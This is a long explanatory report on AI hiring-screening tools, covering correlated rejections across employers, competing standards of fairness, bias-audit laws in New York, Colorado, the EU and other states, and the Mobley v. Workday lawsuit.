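An applicant who is rejected unfairly can usually apply elsewhere. This works less well if the other employers use the same tool. Suppose ten employers each reject a candidate with probability 0.5. If they decide independently, the probability that all ten reject her is:

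0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.1%

If all ten follow the same decision, the probability is 50%. Each employer rejects half of its applicants in both cases, so an audit of any one employer would find no difference.

Suppose ten employers use the same screening tool, and there is a 50% chance that it rejects a particular applicant at all of them. Human review can lower her risk of being rejected everywhere if recruiters see the people the tool rejected. If each employer's recruiter independently overrules one in ten of the tool's decisions, the probability that all ten reject her falls to about 17% (0.5 × 0.9¹⁰). If recruiters see only the candidates the tool recommends, the probability stays at 50% or above.

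Human employers aren't fully independent either. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) notes that managers with the same prejudices will wrongly reject similar people.

Bommasani and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 4 million real applications to 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The vendor, pymetrics, had applicants play online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. Its models, which were not language models, compared applicants' play with that of the employer's current staff. Employers shared 42 of the models, but few applicants encountered the same one at two employers. However, pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against them in many applications.

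Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% received no recommendation. Pymetrics recommended roughly half of applicants, so the example above gives a rough comparison. The 4% is far above the 0.1% expected from independent decisions, but closer to that than to the 50% expected from identical ones.

Some of the excess may arise because any competent employer rejects weak applicants more often, even when employers decide separately and don't share a vendor. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment by Kline and colleagues, in which rejections by different employers looked independent. But Kline's team designed its invented applicants to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ. A fairer comparison would follow real people applying to employers that use different vendors.

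The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. The researchers then simulated people applying to more positions, but only ones connected to their real applications through other applicants. An applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. A recommendation only moved the applicant on to a human recruiter.

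Combining data from many employers can also hide racial disparities. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, which passes the four-fifths rule. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, 10.6% of them failed the rule for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. Those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

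It isn't clear whether screening with language models produces more or fewer repeated rejections. Two employers using the same model may enter different requirements and cut-offs, and the model may score the same résumé differently on another run. But using different models doesn't guarantee independent decisions, because developers often train them on similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore simulates hiring markets that range from every firm using the same model to each firm using a randomly chosen one.

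Philosophers disagree about whether shared tools are unfair in themselves. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that some common objections fail and the others aren't decisive. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) cites the opposing view of Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who consider it unfair to exclude someone systematically even if the tool is accurate overall.

Whether repeated rejections are unfair depends on the reason for them. Ten hospitals are right to reject a surgeon who has no licence, but if ten employers use a tool that wrongly marks down career breaks, an engineer who took one suffers from the same mistake ten times. An accurate tool makes fewer such mistakes, but when every employer uses it, the mistakes it does make fall on the same people.

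## What would a fair model do?

An audit can show that a model advances more women than men with the same record, but calling that a fault requires a standard of fairness. Several current models slightly favour Black applicants. One reader will call this discrimination, and another partial compensation for the interviews those applicants lose elsewhere. Both readers accept the numbers, so more audit data won't settle the argument.

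### Treating everyone the same

Under equal treatment, changing the name on the engineer's application should not change the result. Gao and colleagues apply this standard to their own results, writing that a screener that favours either group "fails the basic requirement of equal treatment". Rozado also describes the biases he found as unequal treatment, and he recommends hiding gender and ethnicity from the model. But he wants organisations to monitor how each group fares overall as well, and to say openly which kind of fairness they have chosen.

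The best argument for equal treatment is that an employer owes each applicant a decision based on things relevant to the job. If a man loses an interview because the tool prefers women's names, the success of other men elsewhere doesn't make up for it. Equal treatment also means that employers don't have to decide which groups deserve help.

The main objection to identical treatment is that it can misjudge people whose circumstances differ. *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) describes a hypothetical technology company whose model predicts job performance partly from the number of optional computer science courses an applicant took. Minority students took fewer, partly because they felt alienated in those classes, so the number is a poor measure of their ability. A model that ignores race learns to value the courses mostly from majority applicants' data, and it rejects strong minority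 candidates as a result. A model that weighs the courses differently for each group would be more accurate and, by many definitions, fairer, but it could fail a name-swap audit that the first model would pass.

It can also be unclear what counts as a preference. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) discusses the dating app Breeze, whose developers asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether adjusting their algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as everyone else would be preferential treatment. The institute said that it wouldn't be, and that Breeze had a duty to act. Weerts and colleagues argue that many such adjustments only stop a tool from discriminating, because its data and predictions were never neutral. For a hiring tool, this defence needs evidence that the data understate a group's ability, which a name-swap audit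 can't provide.

### Making up for discrimination elsewhere

Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *The AI Fairness Myth*, argue that fairness sometimes requires "deliberate, context-aware preferential treatment" of disadvantaged groups. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that social and economic inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. They answer the charge of reverse discrimination by arguing that software inherits the biases in historical data, so leaving it alone isn't neutral. They also cite a review of 194 studies, 63% of which concluded that affirmative action had improved outcomes for the minorities it was meant to help. That review covers affirmative action in general, and they acknowledge that their own proposal for AI is untested.

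In hiring, for example, if half of all employers favoured white names as much as the employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment did, and the other half used a tool that favoured Black names by the same amount, Black and white applicants would have equal chances overall. Making the tool neutral would then make the job market less equal.

People's views of such a tool depend partly on what they believe about the facts. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) points out that people who think the data are biased see an adjustment as a correction, while others see it as reverse discrimination. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) argues that people will support "affirmative algorithms" in a field only if they see that field as unjust. Better evidence about discrimination could therefore narrow the dispute,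 though it won't persuade anyone who objects to group preferences on principle.

The main objection is that the gains and losses fall on the wrong individuals. A white applicant whom the tool rejects may never have benefited from a prejudiced employer. The Court of Justice of the European Union has a similar concern about automatic preferences. Weerts and colleagues explain that it ruled against an employer that gave women automatic priority over equally qualified men, but accepted a similar policy that allowed exceptions when a particular man had strong reasons in his favour. A preference built into a model does not allow such exceptions.

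Someone who accepts correction in principle still has little reason to defend the tilts in current models. Nepomuceno and Petrillo want people to choose preferences deliberately and measure their effects, whereas the models' tilts seem to be side effects of training. The tilts also don't match need. The models that Wang, Shen and Thaler tested penalised disabled applicants on average, although human employers already treat this group worst.

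The tilts can even depend on how an employer words an advert. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), most models gave non-white candidates higher scores when the language was inclusive, but Mistral gave them lower scores when the language was subtly exclusionary. In Keita and colleagues' study, the models favoured men on pay, which callback rates don't measure. That weakens the argument that the tilts are justified because women still lose out on pay.

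### Being right about averages

Another possible standard is accuracy. An employer can't observe ability directly, so it may combine an applicant's own results with the average for the applicant's group. Economists call this statistical discrimination. A simple version is:

estimate = r × (applicant's test score) + (1 − r) × (group's average score)

Here r is the reliability of the test, from 0 to 1. Suppose two applicants both score 80, but one belongs to a group that averages 70 and the other to a group that averages 60. If r is 0.6, the employer estimates their abilities at 76 and 72. If r is 0.9, the estimates are 79 and 78, so better information about individuals reduces the effect of the group average.

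The employer in this example need not dislike either group. If the averages are correct, its estimates will be more accurate on average than estimates that ignore the groups. This is the argument for letting a model reflect real differences, and it is strong in medicine, where a doctor who ignored a patient's sex would misjudge some risks.

The moral objection is that the employer marks down a person for other people's results. Ho and Xiang describe two relevant US Supreme Court cases. One was about a law that set a higher minimum drinking age for men. Police had arrested 2% of men in the age group for driving under the influence, compared with 0.18% of women, but the law also restricted the other 98% of men. The other case was about a pension plan that charged women more because they live longer on average. The court ruled against both the law and the plan, and wrote in the pension case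 that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason".

An average may also be the result of an earlier injustice. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) cites studies that link redlining, the former practice of marking some American neighbourhoods, many of them Black, as bad places to lend, to lower home ownership and worse health today. A lender that used these facts to refuse loans could make accurate predictions and still prolong the harm. The paper notes that a prediction can guide help as well as punishment. For example, a city could use a forecast of where crime will occur to improve the surroundings there instead of sending more police.

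It isn't clear that language models are accurate about groups. Wang, Shen and Thaler found that models behave somewhat like employers who discriminate statistically. The models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit than others for the same general skills, but penalised all three groups when work experience was missing. They leave open whether the assumptions behind this pattern are correct. Anyone defending a model's tilt as accurate would have to compare its scores with the candidates' later performance at work.

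### Matching human averages

Choi and colleagues, whose HEXACO audit used people's self-descriptions as a baseline, recommend such baselines over "abstract or universal ideals" because what counts as calibrated depends on the population a model serves. But they say that their categories, such as "suppression" for a gap well below the human one and "amplification" for a gap well above it, are not a ranking of the models, and that the ideal behaviour depends on the norm one adopts.

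Without a human baseline, auditors will find it hard to tell whether an effect size of d = 0.5 is large. A model that denied every average difference between women and men would mislead a psychology student who asked about those differences.

However, a human average leads to strange conclusions when it is the target for hiring tools. HyperCLOVA X rated men and women almost alike in Korean, which counts as suppression against that average, although many employers would want this from a tool that assesses individuals. In the survey behind the baseline, differences between the sexes were larger in countries with more gender equality, so a model that matched them would have to describe women as more emotional, relative to men, in those countries than in others.

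Matching human decisions would be worse, because the model would copy employers' preference for white names. A human average is a useful reference point, but treating it as a norm requires further justification.

### When a model should treat groups differently

Identical treatment can be unfair to disabled people. An applicant who uses a screen reader may need more time for an online test, and a fixed time limit would partly measure the screen reader's speed. Wang, Shen and Thaler note that US disability law emphasises reasonable accommodation, not merely identical treatment. EU law generally allows measures to help disadvantaged groups without requiring them, but Weerts and colleagues point out that it does require reasonable accommodation for disabled people. Unlike the tilts in the hiring audits, accommodation changes the conditions of the test without adding points to the result.

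In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recognise when group membership matters. They found that 32 of 37 existing fairness benchmarks were built on the assumption that a model should ignore it. Their test has 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which require distinguishing between two groups and half treating them alike. In one question, a clothing store bans headwear, and the model has to choose which item the store might refuse to let an interviewee wear. The correct answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for religious practice.

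They used two scores:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + uncalled-for distinctions)

Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly distinguishes between groups in 200 of 1,000 that do not. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 0.60, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75.

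In late 2024, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on popular fairness tests, but seldom above 0.75 on tests of difference awareness. Instructions to be unbiased nearly always lowered difference awareness. For example, a model might correctly say that women were overrepresented in an occupation but, when told to be unbiased, say that neither sex was.

Half of the test concerns values, and the answer key for that half favors some values over others. One set of questions is about whether to make an effort to recruit more Black Americans, more white Americans or neither into an occupation. For college-level teaching, where Black Americans are underrepresented, "neither" counts as wrong. A supporter of equal treatment might disagree with that scoring. Wang, Phan and colleagues accept that users may hold other values and advise them to choose the question sets that suit their purpose.

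In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether a situation justified treating groups differently before answering the question. On the four question sets about values, this method produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and set.

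However, the models often got the first step wrong. Half of the situations justified a distinction, but Llama 3 8B classified nearly all of them as justifying one, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 11% to 97% of them, depending on the set. On two of the four sets, giving the models the correct decision or its opposite hardly changed their final answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from pushing models to make distinctions more often, whether or not they can identify when one is justified.

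### Why a score can't be fair in every way

In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the risk score in the Wisconsin sentencing case, was biased. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, it rated Black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Its developer replied that Black and white people rated high risk were about equally likely to reoffend. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings can be true of the same score, and that a better formula usually can't satisfy both standards of fairness.

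The same problem can arise in hiring. Suppose a tool labels each applicant "strong" or "weak", and 100 people from each of two groups apply. The tool is calibrated, so its labels mean the same thing in both groups: 80% of "strong" applicants and 20% of "weak" ones are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 35 |
| Labelled "strong" | 50, of whom 40 are qualified | 25, of whom 20 are qualified |
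| Labelled "weak" | 50, of whom 10 are qualified | 75, of whom 15 are qualified |
| Qualified people the tool misses | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 35 (43%) |
| Unqualified people it calls "strong" | 10 of 50 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |

A recruiter can trust the labels equally for both groups, but a qualified person in group B is more than twice as likely to be missed. To reduce that risk to 20%, the tool would have to move eight more qualified people in group B to "strong". It can't distinguish the qualified "weak" applicants from the rest, so it would have to move about 40 of them to include those eight. Group B would then have 65 "strong" applicants, of whom only 28 (43%) would be qualified, and the label would no longer mean the same thing in both groups.

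Chouldechova gives the general relationship:

f = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

Here f is the share of unqualified people the tool calls "strong", p is the share of the group that is qualified (the base rate), v is the share of "strong" labels that are correct, and m is the share of qualified people the tool misses. If v and m are the same for both groups but p differs, f must differ too. In the COMPAS data, p is the share of defendants who reoffended, which was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

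Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibrated scores can have balanced errors only when the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Even approximate calibration and balance require one of these cases to hold approximately. The result applies to human judgement as well as software, and to tools that never receive a person's group.

Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) replies that the dilemma comes from studying one decision in isolation. If group B has fewer qualified applicants because its members couldn't afford training, paying for training would reduce the gap that causes the conflict. That is a good reason to look beyond the software, but an employer choosing whom to interview this week still has to decide which error matters more. The base rates may also be inaccurate. COMPAS researchers often measure reoffending by new arrests, which depend on policing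 as well as crime, and hiring data depend on someone's opinion of who is qualified.

### Certifying a model for every use

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that no general-purpose model can be fair across all its uses. A lender may want to keep gender out of its decisions, but a doctor may need to know a patient's sex. Removing this information from the model would help with the first task but harm the second. Developers also can't test every combination of task, population and personal characteristic.

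Fair parts can also combine into an unfair system. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and applicants must pass two filters, each of which would pass 50 men and 50 women. If both filters pass the same 50 men, but the second passes only the 50 women the first rejects, then 50 men and no women will pass both.

Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their argument isn't a mathematical proof and that new definitions of fairness might avoid some of the problems. They also suggest that models may eventually be able to follow a general instruction to apply the right standard in each context. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that current models often can't tell which standard applies.

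A certificate can be limited to particular uses. A vendor that sells a tool for shortlisting engineers in one country knows roughly who will apply and what it will be used to decide, so the vendor can choose a standard and test for it. The impossibility argument is a good reason to doubt a developer who calls a model fair in general, but it doesn't excuse a vendor or employer from testing a particular tool. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend this kind of specific testing. They also want developers to share data on how people use their models, which would help outsiders decide what to test.

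## Which laws require bias audits, and what do those audits show?

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that in July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The audits compare how often a tool selects people of different races and sexes. Most other laws on hiring software instead require steps such as telling applicants about the tool or keeping records of how it works.

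### Who New York's law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. The law covers a tool only if it produces a simplified output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An employer needs an audit only if it relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If the tool's score counts for 30% of a decision and a test counts for 40%, the law doesn't apply. Two employers can therefore use the same tool while only one needs an audit.

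The law also doesn't cover some of the stages that could harm the engineer with the two-year gap. Software that searches a database for people to contact is exempt because those people haven't applied for the job, according to the department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). A plain summary of her résumé probably isn't covered either, since it isn't a score, label or recommendation.

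An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use it, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial stake in either. Vendors may arrange the audit, but the employer is responsible for making sure it is done.

### How auditors calculate the impact ratio

For a tool that selects people or sorts them into categories, the auditor uses selection rates:

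impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

In one of the department's examples, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.98.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and works out what share of each group scored above it:

impact ratio = group's share above the median / highest group's share above the median

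In the department's example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.82.

The median makes different tools easy to compare, but few employers use it as their cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, women are selected at a quarter of the rate of men.

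The auditor repeats the calculation for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex and racial or ethnic category. The law doesn't require audits to cover age, disability or religion.

The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates, and the impact ratios. It must also state when it began using the tool and how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. At least 10 business days in advance, the employer must tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. Applicants can ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

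Failing to audit, publish or give notice carries a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer with a very poor ratio can keep using the tool unless another law forbids it.

### The four-fifths rule

Most readers of these audits compare the ratios with 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies have generally treated a ratio below that level as evidence of adverse impact. But the EEOC itself has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note in *Auditing the Audits*.

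If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 35/50 = 0.70, which is flagged. If it selects 50% of men and 48% of women, the ratio is 0.96, which is not. But the smaller gap could come entirely from the applicants' names, in which case 20 of every 1,000 women would lose an interview because of their sex. That is disparate treatment despite the high ratio. The larger gap might come from a difference in relevant qualifications. The human employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment discriminated by race but would still pass, with a ratio of about 0.92.

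The rule can also rank tools in the wrong order. Among the three imaginary tools choosing from 100 men and 100 women, the one that judged women's applications badly shortlisted 30 of each sex, so its ratio is 1.00 and it passes. The one that shortlisted half of the qualified people of each sex has a ratio of 0.67 and fails. The rule correctly fails the tool that marked down career breaks, which has a ratio of 0.40.

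A single selection can also change a small group's ratio substantially. In the department's example of a selection audit, the tool picks 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rules let auditors omit the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, but they must still publish the group's numbers.

Dividing by the highest rate makes this worse, for the same reason that the range across six groups exaggerated bias in AgentFairBench. Suppose a tool selects people by coin toss, and each of the 14 combined groups has 20 applicants. On average, the highest selection rate would be about 69% and the lowest about 31%, a ratio of roughly 0.45 from chance alone.

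### What employers published

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if looking for a job, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to shops or warehouses.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that the definition doesn't cover its tool, and outsiders can't check. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped using its tools for New York jobs.

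Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but these reports may leave out bad results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Several also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Employers have a good reason to hide a bad result, since applicants could use it in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more than the fines.

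Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is a share of audits, so it can't be compared directly with the nine low ratios out of 386 in Wright's sample. An audit can contain 23 ratios. If every audit did, and each ratio were as likely to be low as in Wright's sample, about 42% of audits would include at least one low ratio. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

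The quality of the data is a bigger worry. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and sometimes of most. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have if all the unknown applicants belonged to it:

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

In this formula, n is the number of applicants known to belong to the group, s is how many of them the tool selected, and x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. Suppose the most selected group has a rate of 50%, and the tool selected 45 of 100 known applicants from another group (s = 45, n = 100). The published ratio is 0.90. With 50 unknown applicants (x = 50), the second group's true rate could be from 45/150 (30%) to 95/150 (63%), and the ratio from 0.60 to 1.27.

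By this method, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. This is a worst case, because the applicants whose group is unknown are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits revealed almost nothing about the tool. The law allows invented "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and one auditor used a random number generator to produce the scores. Auditors may also pool data from several employers and different kinds of job, which can hide biases that cancel each other out and makes it hard to tell how any one employer's applicants fared.

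### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller also tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 helpline, and three quarters of the calls never reached the department. The operator told one caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

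The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers comply. Applicants also can't easily complain about a tool they haven't been told about. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill that gap (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

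The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better handling of complaints and closer checks of audits, but it declined to look systematically for violations that nobody had reported. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, though their firm sells these audits and so benefits if employers also expect stricter enforcement.

The law itself has seen little visible change. New York has a new mayor and the department has a new commissioner since the review, but their first initiatives in January 2026 concerned hidden fees and subscriptions, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how these tools affect the city's own employees but does not change the audit rules.

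### Colorado's reversal

Colorado's first AI act, passed in 2024, was more ambitious. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, including hiring. Deployers would also have needed a risk management programme and impact assessments, which are written analyses of how a system could affect people.

None of this took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the state postponed the start from February to June 2026, and that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in April. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay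 the new law.

The new act drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. Instead, a company that sells a tool must tell employers the tool's intended uses, its known limitations and the categories of data used to train it. Employers must tell applicants that they use the tool, and both sellers and employers must keep records for three years. If the tool materially influences a rejection, the employer has 30 days to explain the tool's role in plain language and to say how the applicant can get more information.

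A rejected applicant can also correct factual errors in the data and ask for a human review. The reviewer must have training, authority to change the decision and access to the main evidence, and must not default to the tool's output. These requirements address several of the weaknesses that Green found in human oversight. However, employers only have to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer with thousands of applicants might argue that it can't afford to.

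The main argument for the change is cost. Companies had warned that the 2024 act would be expensive to follow and might drive technology firms out of the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026). A duty to send notices is also easier to follow than a duty to prevent discrimination, because experts disagree about what a fair tool would do. The new act also covers some employers that New York's law misses, because it requires only that a tool's output affect the outcome and be more than a trivial factor in it.

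The argument against the law is that it doesn't require anyone to look for bias. The engineer could learn that software influenced her rejection and correct a wrong date on her record. She couldn't learn that the tool gives lower scores to women, because that requires comparing many applicants, and she has no right to correct the score itself. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, but she would need evidence to prove it, and the impact assessments might have provided some.

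The act's coverage also has gaps. It exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer, although Rickman's study of care records showed that summaries can differ by sex. It also exempts general chatbots whose makers don't market them for important decisions and whose terms forbid such use. A recruiter who ignores those terms and asks a chatbot to choose between two finalists might fall outside the act.

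Only the state's attorney general can enforce the duties to give notice, keep records and offer review. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix any fixable violation, according to the legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The act helps people who sue under existing discrimination law in one way, by voiding contract terms that shift the cost of a company's own discrimination to another company.

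### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes most software for recruiting, selecting, promoting or dismissing people as high-risk. Lewis Silkin point out in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) that not every system used in employment is high-risk.

The Act regulates how high-risk systems are developed and used, but it doesn't prescribe an impact ratio. A vendor must manage risks, examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. An employer must assign competent people to that oversight, follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the tool and inform the people it affects. Vendors of hiring tools generally assess their own compliance instead of using an outside auditor.

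These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force in late July and moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Europe's existing laws against discrimination apply in the meantime.

The omnibus also made it easier to test for bias. An auditor can't compare selection rates without knowing who belongs to which group, but European privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. The 2024 Act let vendors of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards such as restricting access and deleting the data afterwards. Orrick reports that the omnibus extends the legal basis for this processing.

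New York doesn't let auditors use software to guess an applicant's race or sex when that data is missing. This avoids errors and an invasion of privacy, but auditors have to rely on what applicants choose to disclose.

### Illinois, Connecticut and California

Since January 2026, an employer in Illinois commits a civil rights violation if it uses AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or uses zip codes as a proxy for one. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes this as a disparate-impact standard. Illinois doesn't require an audit, so an employer could break the law without knowing it. Employers must also notify workers that they use AI, but the state has postponed the rules on how to do so.

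Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires detailed notices to applicants and employees but, again, no audit. It adds a different incentive to test, because a court may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when hearing a discrimination claim. The employer can't defend itself by blaming the tool. Lawmakers removed an earlier requirement to tell people the main reasons for a decision against them.

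California's privacy rules give people rights before a decision is made, while the rights Colorado gives them mostly apply afterwards. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), people in California can ask how a company uses automated decision-making and opt out of it whatever the outcome. Opting out may protect one applicant, but it doesn't show whether the tool is biased.

### Federal policy

While states were writing these laws, the federal government was moving away from disparate impact liability. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The Justice Department went further in June 2026 by issuing an opinion against the EEOC's hiring guidelines, which the EEOC itself has proposed to withdraw.

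The four-fifths rule comes from those hiring guidelines. Withdrawing them would remove the rule's official federal basis, but New York's audits would continue, because the city wrote the formula for the impact ratio into its own rules. Workers could also still sue, as the plaintiffs did in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about screening software.

The administration has opposed state AI laws as well. A December 2025 presidential order created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination by name. Colorado replaced its act five months later, after what Holland & Knight (2026) call months of legal and political pressure. Industry had objected since 2024, so it is unclear how much the federal pressure mattered.

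### Which test answers which question

| Question | Evidence needed | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool select some groups less often? | Selection rates for real applicants | New York requires an audit; Illinois bans discriminatory effects but requires no audit |
| Does a name or other group cue change the result? | Identical applications with different cues | None of these laws requires the test, but it could support a claim of disparate treatment |
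| Did the companies take reasonable care? | Records of data checks, testing and human review | The EU will require much of this from December 2027; Colorado requires some records and reviews from January 2027 |

An employer can pass one of these tests and fail another. Good records show what a company checked, but a regulator still needs to see the results to know whether the tool is biased.

New York could close part of this gap without a new kind of audit. Its rules allow test data only when real data are scarce, and they set no standard for how auditors create test data. The city could require auditors to test matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name and to report the results alongside the real selection rates, with both calculated at the employer's actual cut-off. The published results would then include the effect of a name as well as each group's selection rate.

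## Who has been held liable when a screening tool is accused of discrimination?

As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have weighed the evidence about an AI screening tool and found an employer, vendor or developer liable for discrimination. The best-known case, *Mobley v. Workday*, is nearly four years old and hasn't reached trial. The judge has ruled on which claims can continue and who can join the lawsuit, but not on whether the software discriminated.

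One employer, the online tutoring company iTutorGroup, paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle an EEOC lawsuit alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. A settlement isn't a finding of liability, and the alleged rule was a simple age limit that doesn't require AI.

### The case against Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software employers use to collect and screen applications, and got none of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, for race, age and disability discrimination.

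Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 for lack of supporting facts but let him file another (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*). In July 2024, she ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent and allowed the disparate impact claims to continue (Lin, 2024, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*). She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because Mobley hadn't plausibly alleged that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they make a plausible case.

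On 16 May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over about the age claim. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers those who applied through Workday on or after 24 September 2020 and whom Workday's AI did not recommend. People must choose to join a collective action like this one, whereas a class action usually covers everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out. Preliminary certification requires little evidence, and its only direct effect is to allow the notice.

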